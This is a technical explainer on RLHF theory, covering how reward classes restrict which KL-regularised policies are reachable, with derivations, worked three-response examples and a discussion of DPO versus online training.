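# What RLHF can and cannot reach when the reward is restricted to a class

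## How RLHF turns a reward into a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful tone or a faithful summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) dates the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between stretches of play to train agents on Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended it to language models, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

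RLHF is now one of several training stages. It typically follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and often precedes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert shows the combined effect of these stages with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only had its initial training on text, gave the right name and then drifted into fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

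RLHF gives each response a reward, a number for how good the response is, and trains the model towards responses with high rewards. The developer picks the reward function from a limited class, such as every scoring function that a certain neural network can compute, or every weighted sum of a few measured features. That class limits the behaviours that training can produce.

### Prompts, responses and policies

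A language model receives a prompt, x, and produces a complete response, y. A policy, π, assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to every prompt, so a language model is a policy. The model builds y out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. But RLHF usually scores only the finished response, and the response does not determine the next prompt, so most of the theory can treat y as a single choice among all possible responses.

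The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stands before RLHF, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. Training starts from a copy of it.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the first stage the model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer needs to turn a pile of such choices into a function r(x,y). The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

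P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting then proceeds by maximum likelihood: out of all the reward functions in the collection, the developer looks for the one under which the recorded choices were most probable. With y_w for the winner of each comparison and y_l for the loser, that means maximising

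Σ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

over the whole dataset. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out, this is ordinary logistic regression. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 2 costs 0.13 in lost log-likelihood, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

The fit recovers the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1. If they choose it every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, and the scores stay finite only if the function class limits them or training stops early. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparison data only once, to avoid overfitting.

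To build a reward model, developers normally take a language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with a small one that outputs a single score. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption about people. Swamy and colleagues call it unreasonable when the data combine many raters' choices, but like nearly everyone else, they adopt it, in their case for most of the paper.

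### From a reward to a policy

The second stage adjusts the policy so that its responses score well, but charges it for moving away from the reference policy. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses from π. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt,

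KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

and the objective averages this over prompts as well. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Take a policy that always gives one particular response, to which the reference policy assigned a probability of 1%. Its divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Under the objective it beats the untouched reference policy only if that response scores more than 4.6β above the reference policy's average. The number β sets the price of departure: with a large β the policy stays close to home, and with a small β it chases the reward harder.

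*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason to penalise departure from the original model, which is that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) adds a reason that would hold even for a flawless reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. That policy loses the original model's variety, and its probabilities are no longer useful as a measure of uncertainty. Researchers have seen versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

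RLHF traditionally trains the model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), because text consists of discrete tokens and the developer cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the network's weights. The algorithm scores responses the model generates, subtracts the penalty, and makes those that did better than expected more likely. InstructGPT's PPO run used about 31,000 prompts.

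### The closed-form optimum

If the policy may be any probability distribution whatever, the second stage has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses to the prompt, so it does not depend on π.

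The derivation takes a few lines. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses from π, of

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Since r = β log exp(r/β), the two terms combine into

−β log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

By the definition of π*, the square bracket equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Substituting that and averaging over π gives

objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

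The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues give the proof in detail, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it for agents that act over many steps.

The last line shows that π* maximises the objective and that every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. When r is the true reward, the objective is the policy's regularised value, so we can rank two imperfect policies by their KL divergence from the true optimum.

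A small case shows the formula at work. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 46% | 18% | 4% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 29% | 16% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 23% | 53% | 80% |

The policy barely changes at β = 10, but by β = 0.5 it puts most of the probability on C. As β falls, response B first gains probability and then loses it, because a response is more likely than under the reference policy only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), and that threshold rises. At β = 1 the threshold is 1.03, just above B's reward.

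For any two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and the odds are

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β ).

Rafailov and colleagues mostly set β to 0.1 in their experiments. At that value, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e¹⁰, about 22,000. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever finite reward it gets. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

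### What a reward leaves undetermined

Suppose we add to the reward a term that depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so f(x) cancels in the difference r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂). The Bradley–Terry probabilities are therefore unchanged, and no amount of comparison data can determine f(x).

Adding f(x) to the reward does not change the optimum either. It multiplies each term π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β), and it multiplies their sum, Z(x), by the same factor, so the factor cancels. In the example above, adding 5 to all three rewards would leave every percentage in the table unchanged. The second stage therefore does not need the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined, and Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards that differ only by such a constant as equivalent.

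Doubling all the rewards makes the predicted preferences more lopsided, so comparison data can distinguish the original rewards from the doubled ones. It also concentrates the optimal policy more on high-reward responses, unless β doubles too, because the policy depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β.

### Running the formula backwards

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model by solving the closed form for the reward:

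r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is constant for each prompt, so it cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward of a policy π, meaning the reward for which π is optimal. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy's weights directly to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. It needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling during training. In a Reddit summarisation test judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The inversion assumes that the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail when the policy's form is restricted.

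### Why the classes are always restricted

The policy class is the set of policies that the trained network can represent. The derivation of π* assumed that this class contains every distribution, which Gopalan and colleagues call the tabular case, with one free number for each pair of prompt and response. No language model comes close to this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and a network has at most trillions of weights. If π* lies outside the policy class, the shortfall formula implies that the best policy in the class is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*, averaged over prompts, though training may not find it.

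The reward class, R, is the set of reward functions the reward model can represent. It is always limited, for reasons that vary with the method. A neural reward model, for example, has a finite number of weights. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly give it the same architecture as the policy and often start it from the same checkpoint. This makes R large, but still far smaller than the set of all functions of x and y.

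Other classes are small by design. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of the form r(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩. Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d measured features of the prompt and response, θ is a list of d weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training changes only θ. A developer who froze a language model and trained only the scoring layer on top would be searching a class of this kind. Classes of rewards computed by a program, such as 1 if a mathematical answer matches the key and 0 if not, are at the narrow end and may contain only a few functions, or just one.

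A true reward is realizable if the reward class contains it or a version of it shifted by a constant for each prompt. An optimal policy is realizable if the policy class contains it. A class that lacks its target is misspecified. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is exactly ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩ for some θ*. This realizability assumption makes proofs much easier, but it is hard to defend when a short list of features must represent human preferences.

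Suppose the only feature is the length of the response, but people care about accuracy. Two responses of equal length, one right and one wrong, then get equal rewards from every member of R. By the odds formula, the optimum keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy, regardless of how many comparisons are collected or how small β is. The reachable policies of R, written Π(R), are the policies that are KL-regularised optima for some reward in R. In this example, none of them favours the right answer over the wrong one any more than the reference policy does.

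## Which policies a reward class can reach

When response length is the only feature, training clearly cannot favour a right answer over an equally long wrong one. For most reward classes and policies, it is less obvious whether the class can reach the policy. Solving the closed form for the reward gives a test of whether a policy π belongs to Π(R) for a given reward class R.

### The reachability test

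If the policy class is unrestricted and π is reachable, then π is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward r in R. Solving the closed form of that optimum for r, as in DPO, shows that r equals the implicit reward of π plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt.

Now suppose instead that β log(π/π_ref) + c(x) equals some r in R, where c is any function of the prompt. Then π_ref exp(r/β) = π exp(c(x)/β). The probabilities π(y|x) sum to one, so summing both sides over responses gives Z(x) = exp(c(x)/β). Dividing by Z(x) leaves π on the right and the optimum for r on the left. Putting the two directions together:

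π is reachable exactly when β log(π/π_ref) + c(x) lies in R for some function c of the prompt.

In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that if a policy π is optimal for a reward r, then r − β log(π/π_ref) takes the same value for every response to a prompt. They call this property "generation consistency". They also prove that a policy with this property is optimal for r if it has the same support as the reference policy π_ref, meaning that both give positive probability to the same responses. If π never gives a response that π_ref sometimes gives, the implicit reward of that response is minus infinity, so no finite reward makes π optimal.

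Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes c(x):

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

Multiplying the odds of y₁ against y₂ by k requires a reward gap of β log k between the two responses. At β = 0.1, doubling the odds of a right answer takes a gap of only 0.07. But a single reward in R must produce the required gaps for every prompt and every pair of responses at once, and most small classes contain no such reward. For instance, if R consists of weighted sums of fixed features, it reaches only policies whose log-ratio to the reference is also a weighted sum of those features, up to a constant per prompt.

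The condition can also serve as a training objective. Tang and colleagues' algorithm, AGRO, adjusts the policy to reduce the variance of r − β log(π/π_ref) across responses to the same prompt. This variance is zero only at the optimum. The responses do not have to come from the policy being trained. In a small tabular experiment with responses drawn from the reference policy, AGRO converged to π*, while a standard KL-regularised policy gradient adapted to the same data did not.

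The test applies to exact optima. A training run can end at a policy outside Π(R) if it stops early or if its network cannot represent the optimum.

### No restriction at all

If R contains every function of x and y, it can reach any policy π with the same support as the reference, because the reward β log(π/π_ref) is in R and π is its optimum, with Z(x) = 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove a matching result for rewards. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward gives a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) with the same optimum, so every family of equivalent rewards has one member of this form.

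Families of equivalent rewards thus match one to one with policies that have full support. Removing a family from R removes exactly one policy from Π(R), whether that policy is good or bad. The unrestricted class can reach both the ideal assistant and a policy that nearly always gives the worst available answer.

If multiplying any reward in R by a positive number gives another reward in R, the class reaches the same policies at every β, because the optimum depends only on r/β. Changing β then only changes which reward leads to which policy. A class with a ceiling on its rewards behaves differently.

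### Rewards between 0 and 1

Many theoretical papers assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor exp(r/β) then lies between 1 and exp(1/β). So does Z(x), which is the average of that factor under the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

for every reachable policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, state this bound. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use the version for rewards between 0 and M, where 1/β becomes M/β.

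Satisfying the bound is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be reachable. If R contains all rewards between 0 and 1, a policy π passes the test when some constant c(x) shifts β log(π/π_ref) into that interval. This is possible exactly when the largest ratio π/π_ref on each prompt is at most exp(1/β) times the smallest. For example, suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two responses, each with a reference probability of 50%. The bound would allow one response's probability to rise by a factor of 2.72, past 100%, but the exact condition limits it to e/(1+e), or about 73%.

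In general, a response with reference probability p can reach at most

p exp(1/β) / ( p exp(1/β) + 1 − p ).

At β = 1, a response that starts at 1% probability can reach 2.7%. At β = 0.1 it can reach 99.6%, but a response that starts at one in a million still cannot pass 2.2%. So a rare behaviour can stay rare even if the reward model gives it the maximum reward and every other response zero.

The same bound makes some learning problems easier, since the optimal policy never puts all its probability on one response when the reference policy has alternatives. Wu and colleagues use this overlap to justify a simple procedure. In each round, the learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood, takes its KL-regularised optimum, and draws one response from that policy and one from the reference policy for comparison. The total lost value grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even without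 the bonus that algorithms in learning theory usually add for exploring uncertain responses. The proof assumes that the true reward is in the class. The bound on lost value also contains a factor of exp(1/β), so the guarantee is much weaker at the small values of β that developers use.

### Responses that always tie

As in the length example, if every reward in R gives two responses to a prompt the same score, training keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. The class therefore divides the responses to each prompt into groups, and training can change the total probability of each group but not the relative probabilities of the responses within it.

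Ties in reward matter even when the reward is correct. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of variety when several good answers earn equal rewards. According to the paper's project page (2026), weakening the KL penalty does not make an unusual correct solution more likely relative to a common one. Training can make both more likely, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy.

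The test also gives the reward that would even them out. For y₁ and y₂ to end up equally likely, the reward must satisfy

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π_ref(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ).

If y₂ starts out 100 times as likely as y₁ and β is 0.1, then y₁ needs a bonus of 0.46 to become as likely as y₂. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, adds such bonuses to good responses with low reference probability. This amounts to adding functions that depend on π_ref to the reward class. In their experiments on language models and a molecule-design model, MARA increased diversity without lowering quality.

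Responses with equal rewards would still have equal ratios π/π_ref under a different penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives the optimum for a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. For each penalty in the family, the ratio depends on the response only through its reward.

### What a policy out of reach costs

To measure the harm a restriction does, we need the value that a policy loses relative to π*, the optimum for the true reward r. The derivation of the closed form has already supplied it:

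value(π*) − value(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*).

Tang and colleagues also prove this identity and credit the general result to O'Donoghue's *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (2022). O'Donoghue's version covers multi-step tasks and a wide range of penalties, each with its own measure of divergence. In a multi-step task, the average is taken over the situations the imperfect policy reaches, which may differ from those the optimal policy would reach.

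The smallest possible loss from restricting the reward to R is therefore β times the smallest KL(π ‖ π*) over all π in Π(R). This loss is zero if R contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Otherwise π* is unreachable and every reachable policy has a positive loss, although that loss can be arbitrarily small if R contains rewards arbitrarily close to the true one.

Huang and colleagues work with a class of this sort that contains only a few ready-made reward models of unknown quality. Examples include a reward model trained for another language and a score for overlap with an expert's summary. Each has its own optimal policy and value gap, and the smallest gap is the least loss the class allows. Their algorithm uses these policies to help collect comparisons, preferring those with the highest estimated value. It also keeps learning from people, because even the best of these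 policies may fall short.

Because of the order of the arguments in KL(π ‖ π*), the regularised value penalises a policy fairly lightly for being narrow and heavily for often doing what π* rarely does. If π* splits its probability evenly between two responses and π always gives the first, the loss is β log 2, or 0.69β. If π always gives a response that π* gives 1% of the time, the loss is 4.6β.

When rewards are bounded, a policy's loss limits how much it can neglect the responses π* favours. Huang and colleagues define the coverage of π* by π as the average of π*/π over responses from π*, which is large when π rarely gives responses that π* favours. They prove that this average exceeds 1 by at most the lost value divided by β, multiplied by a factor that depends on β. For rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 9 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. At small β, the theorem therefore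 guarantees good coverage only when the loss is minute, although a policy with a larger loss may still cover π* well.

Errors in the reward also cause a loss of value. Suppose training uses a reward r̂ in place of r and finds the optimal policy for r̂ exactly. Wu and colleagues show that the loss is at most 1/β times the squared difference between r̂ and r, averaged over responses from the optimal policy for some blend of the two rewards. Halving every error divides the squared difference by four. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt causes no loss, so one can subtract it before applying the bound.

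### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3 under the reference policy. Let β = 1, and let the true rewards be ln 4 (about 1.39), ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. The class R contains every reward that gives A and C the same score. If A and C are equally long, any reward that depends only on length is in R.

Without the restriction, the closed form weights the responses 4:3:1, so the optimum π* is (1/2, 3/8, 1/8). Its regularised value is ln Z = ln(8/3) ≈ 0.981. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its value is its average reward, 0.828.

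Because the reference policy is uniform, a policy passes the reachability test exactly when it gives A, B and C positive probabilities, with those of A and C equal. Under any such policy, the average reward over A and C is the mean of ln 4 and 0, which is ln 2. The policy's value would therefore be the same if the true rewards for A, B and C were ln 2, ln 3 and ln 2. That reward is in R, so the closed form applies, with weights 2:3:2. The best reachable policy is (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), with a value of ln(7/3), or about 0.847.

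The identity gives the same loss. The divergence of the best reachable policy from π* is

(2/7) ln(4/7) + (3/7) ln(8/7) + (2/7) ln(16/7) = ln(8/7) ≈ 0.134,

which is the difference between 0.981 and 0.847. Wu and colleagues' bound puts the loss at no more than about 0.3, roughly twice the true figure.

Unrestricted training could gain 0.153 over the reference policy, but restricted training can gain only 0.019, about an eighth as much. People like A best, and π* raises its probability from 33% to 50%. The best reachable policy instead lowers it to 29%, because any increase for A would bring an equal increase for C.

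The averaging step works for any class that contains every reward that is constant within certain groups of responses. The best reachable policy is then the optimum for a reward that gives each group its average true reward, weighted by the reference probabilities.

### The fitted policy

The analysis so far has not used comparison data, but the developer does not know the true rewards and has to fit a member of R to people's choices. Suppose those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and comparisons are unlimited. People then prefer A to B in 4/7 of cases, C to B in 1/4, and A to C in 4/5.

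Let t be the fitted score of A and C minus the score of B. Every reward in R predicts a 50% chance for A against C, so comparisons between those two have no effect on t. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the likelihood is highest where the predicted rate σ(t) matches the average rate at which A and C beat B:

σ(t) = ½ (4/7 + 1/4) = 23/56, so t = ln(23/33) ≈ −0.361.

The best reachable policy requires t = ln(2/3), or about −0.405. The fitted reward therefore leads to a slightly different policy, (23/79, 33/79, 23/79), which has a value of 0.8471, compared with 0.8473 for the best reachable policy.

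That miss is tiny, but more data will not remove it. The best reachable policy depends on the average of the true rewards of A and C. The fit depends on the average of two choice probabilities, and because the sigmoid is curved, the two averages lead to different scores. Swamy and colleagues describe the two stages of RLHF as projections that use the KL divergence in opposite directions. The first selects the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the recorded ones, and the second selects the policy closest to that reward's optimum. The first stage does not measure how far the resulting policy is from π*.

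The miss grows when the comparisons cover the options unevenly. Suppose people compare only A and B. The fit then reproduces their choices exactly, with t = ln(4/3), but it gives C the same high score as A although nobody has judged C. The resulting policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Its expected reward is 0.804 and its regularised value is 0.795, both below the reference policy's 0.828. Training therefore made the policy worse, even though every human judgement was sound, the comparisons were unlimited and the optimisation was exact. With a smaller β, the same fitted gap would have moved the policy further in the wrong direction.

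If people compare only B and C, A gets C's low score, and the policy moves too far towards B. Its expected reward, 0.936, is higher than the reference policy's, but the penalty for the move is larger than the gain.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected true reward | KL from reference | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum, π* | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.105 | 0.124 | 0.981 |
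| Best reachable | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 0.867 | 0.020 | 0.847 |
| Fitted, all pairs equally often | 29.1% | 41.8% | 29.1% | 0.863 | 0.015 | 0.847 |
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.828 | 0 | 0.828 |
| Fitted, only A and B compared | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 0.804 | 0.009 | 0.795 |
| Fitted, only B and C compared | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 0.936 | 0.148 | 0.788 |

Leaving aside comparisons between A and C, the outcome depends only on the share of the remaining comparisons that are A against B rather than C against B. If that share is 7/15, the fitted policy is exactly the best reachable one. If it is above 7/9 or below about 19%, the fitted policy is worse than the reference policy.

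This sensitivity comes from misspecification. If R contained the true reward, that function would match the choice rates for every pair, and any mix of comparisons that linked the three responses would lead to it, given enough data.

### Two separate losses

The total loss of a fitted policy therefore splits into two parts:

value(π*) − value(fitted) = [value(π*) − value(best reachable)] + [value(best reachable) − value(fitted)].

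When people compare only A and B, the total of 0.186 consists of 0.134 from the class and 0.052 from the fit. For a given β and reference policy, only a different class can remove the 0.134, while a better choice of comparisons can shrink the 0.052. Once there are enough comparisons to estimate t accurately, more of the same kind reduce neither part. In a small dataset, random error adds to the part from the fit.

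The comparisons between A and C have no effect on the fit, but they are the clearest evidence of the restriction. People choose A in 80% of them, while every reward in R predicts 50%. The fitted reward can look perfect on pairs of A and B, but a developer who checks it on pairs of A and C will find this discrepancy, which no further training within R can reduce.

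## Reward models that are simpler than the policies they train

In the three-response example, restricting the reward class only did harm, because comparisons were unlimited. Real datasets are finite, which gives a smaller class an advantage because it contains fewer wrong functions that happen to fit the data. Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF benefits from an unintended restriction of this kind. They say the first stage tends to find a fairly simple reward, so training as a whole searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO, which fits the policy to the comparisons directly, searches all the policies its network can represent.

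### Two routes to the same policy

Their argument starts from a puzzle. Training a reward model first can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. The reward model is learned entirely from the comparisons, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. The responses that the policy generates in the second stage add none either, because they are scored by the reward model rather than by people.

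Theorem 2.2 omits the reference policy, which is equivalent to making π_ref uniform, and sets β to 1. The implicit reward of a policy π is then log π(y|x), up to a constant for each prompt. If the reward class R consists of exactly the functions log π(y|x) for policies π in the policy class, then RLHF and direct maximum likelihood produce the same policy for any set of comparisons, however small.

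Direct maximum likelihood selects the policy π̂ whose implicit reward, log π̂, makes the recorded choices most probable. The first stage of RLHF maximises the same likelihood over the same functions, so it also selects log π̂. By the closed form, the optimal policy for that reward is proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂, so the second stage returns the same policy as the direct method.

Theorem 2.3 reintroduces the reference policy and compares RLHF with DPO. The optimum for the reward log π̂ is now proportional to π_ref × π̂, and a network that can represent both factors may be unable to represent their product. The theorem therefore assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the best-fitting policy of all possible policies, both with the reference policy in the formula and without it. Both theorems also assume exact optimisation.

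### Online training wins anyway

In practice, the two routes produce policies of different quality. Offline methods such as standard DPO train on a fixed set of comparisons, while online methods train on responses the model generates during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several groups that got much stronger results by repeatedly collecting new preference pairs with the updated model than by running DPO once on old pairs. Many of these comparisons also change other things, such as the optimiser and the amount of data.

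Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training and tried to vary only the training pairs. Both arms used DPO with the same settings to train language models from the open Pythia family, at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. The offline arm used about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online arm, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. They then drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst.

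GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 test posts, and the researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds. The win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher with online training, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. With 600 posts, sampling error is about 2 points per run, so noise cannot explain the gap. Extra training steps cannot explain it either, because both arms took the same number. With no new human judgements, a round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

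### Five explanations that fall short

The classes in this experiment roughly match, so at least one of the theorems' assumptions must fail. Swamy and colleagues consider five other explanations before offering their own, and they accept that some of the five may contribute.

One explanation is that fresh samples help because feedback may be more useful on responses that the current policy is likely to give. But the reward model only predicts the labels for those responses, using what it learned from the old data. With enough computation, a developer could also derive the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling from the policy.

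That objection is an argument about information, but there is now a relevant experiment. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons and recorded the probability it gave to each choice. They then ran DPO on the same pairs, using a blend of the original choices and these probabilities as the target. On Pythia 2.8B this matched three rounds of online DPO and took 1.55 hours instead of 2.67, without generating any new responses. The "true" preferences came from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, which may favour reward modelling more than human data would. Still, most of the online advantage in that setting evidently came from the reward model rather than from the newly sampled responses.

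A second explanation, that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy, seems to account for only part of the gap. DPO controls the policy's behaviour only on responses in the dataset, so it needs comparisons that cover more of the possible responses. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but does not close it. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying near the reference policy helps little, and in the summarisation experiment both arms had the same regulariser.

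A third possibility is that online training faces an easier optimisation problem. Both arms used the same optimiser for the same number of steps, so the mechanism would have to be subtle. Redundant data can sometimes reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as a Sudoku with more squares filled in is quicker to solve even when the original clues already fixed the answer. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the supervised dataset, nearly tripling the number used for online training, but the win rate barely changed.

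The fourth explanation is that reward models can use a wider range of data than policies can. The human comparisons in the main experiment came from many different models, which might have favoured the reward model. So the researchers built a narrow dataset, with every summary drawn from the supervised policy and every label from GPT-4o. Online training still improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. But when it started from the supervised policy, it only matched offline DPO, which it had clearly outperformed in the main experiment. The researchers find this unsurprising, because online training was in effect relabelling samples from the same source. Still, the tie is hard to explain with their own hypothesis, which implies that the reward model should have kept its advantage.

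The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the reward model picks one. Ordinary reward models picked better summaries than implicit rewards did. They also predicted held-out human choices better on familiar data, and the models ranked in the same order on both measures. Better generalisation therefore needs explaining too, because two models that start from the same checkpoint and train on the same comparisons should do equally well on familiar data unless one has a harder function to learn.

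### Maximum likelihood over fewer policies

Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify but may take an hour to solve. A task has a generation–verification gap if the function needed to judge responses is simpler than the one needed to produce good ones. Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that summarisation is such a task, and that RLHF exploits the gap by learning the judge from human data and then deriving the generator from it.

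Theorem 3.1 connects this idea to the likelihood. Take any subset R_sim of the reward class, where "sim" stands for simple. For each reward in R_sim there is a best policy that the network can represent, and here Π(R_sim) is the set of those policies. Two procedures then compete. RLHF fits a reward r̂ from R_sim by maximum likelihood and finds the best policy for it, π̂_RLHF. Constrained maximum likelihood looks through Π(R_sim) for the policy whose implicit reward makes the recorded choices most probable, π̂_sim. The two policies are the same if

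1. the policy class contains the exact optimum for r̂, and
2. R_sim contains the implicit reward of π̂_sim, up to a constant for each prompt.

L(r) denotes the log-likelihood of the recorded choices under a reward r, and r_π denotes the implicit reward of a policy π. The proof has four steps.

1. By the first assumption, π̂_RLHF is the exact optimum for r̂, so its implicit reward equals r̂ up to a constant for each prompt. Those constants cancel in comparisons, so L(r_π̂_RLHF) = L(r̂).
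2. π̂_RLHF belongs to Π(R_sim), where π̂_sim has the highest likelihood. Hence L(r_π̂_sim) ≥ L(r̂).
3. By the second assumption, the implicit reward of π̂_sim belongs to R_sim, where r̂ has the highest likelihood. Hence L(r_π̂_sim) ≤ L(r̂).
4. The two likelihoods are therefore equal. If only one policy in Π(R_sim) attains the maximum, π̂_RLHF and π̂_sim must be that policy.

The published version has no reference policy, but these steps hold for any π_ref and any β.

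The following example shows why the second assumption is needed. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. A policy that gives A with probability p then has an implicit reward that predicts people will choose A with probability p. Let R_sim contain just two rewards, one predicting that people choose A 60% of the time and the other 95%. Suppose people in fact choose A 70% of the time, and the network cannot give A more often than that. The 60% reward fits the data better, and the network can represent its optimum, so RLHF produces a policy that gives A 60% of the time. But the best representable policy for the 95% reward gives A 70% of the time. Π(R_sim) therefore contains that policy too, and constrained maximum likelihood selects it because it fits the data perfectly. The two procedures disagree because the network cannot represent the optimum for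 the 95% reward, and the best policy it can represent has an implicit reward outside R_sim.

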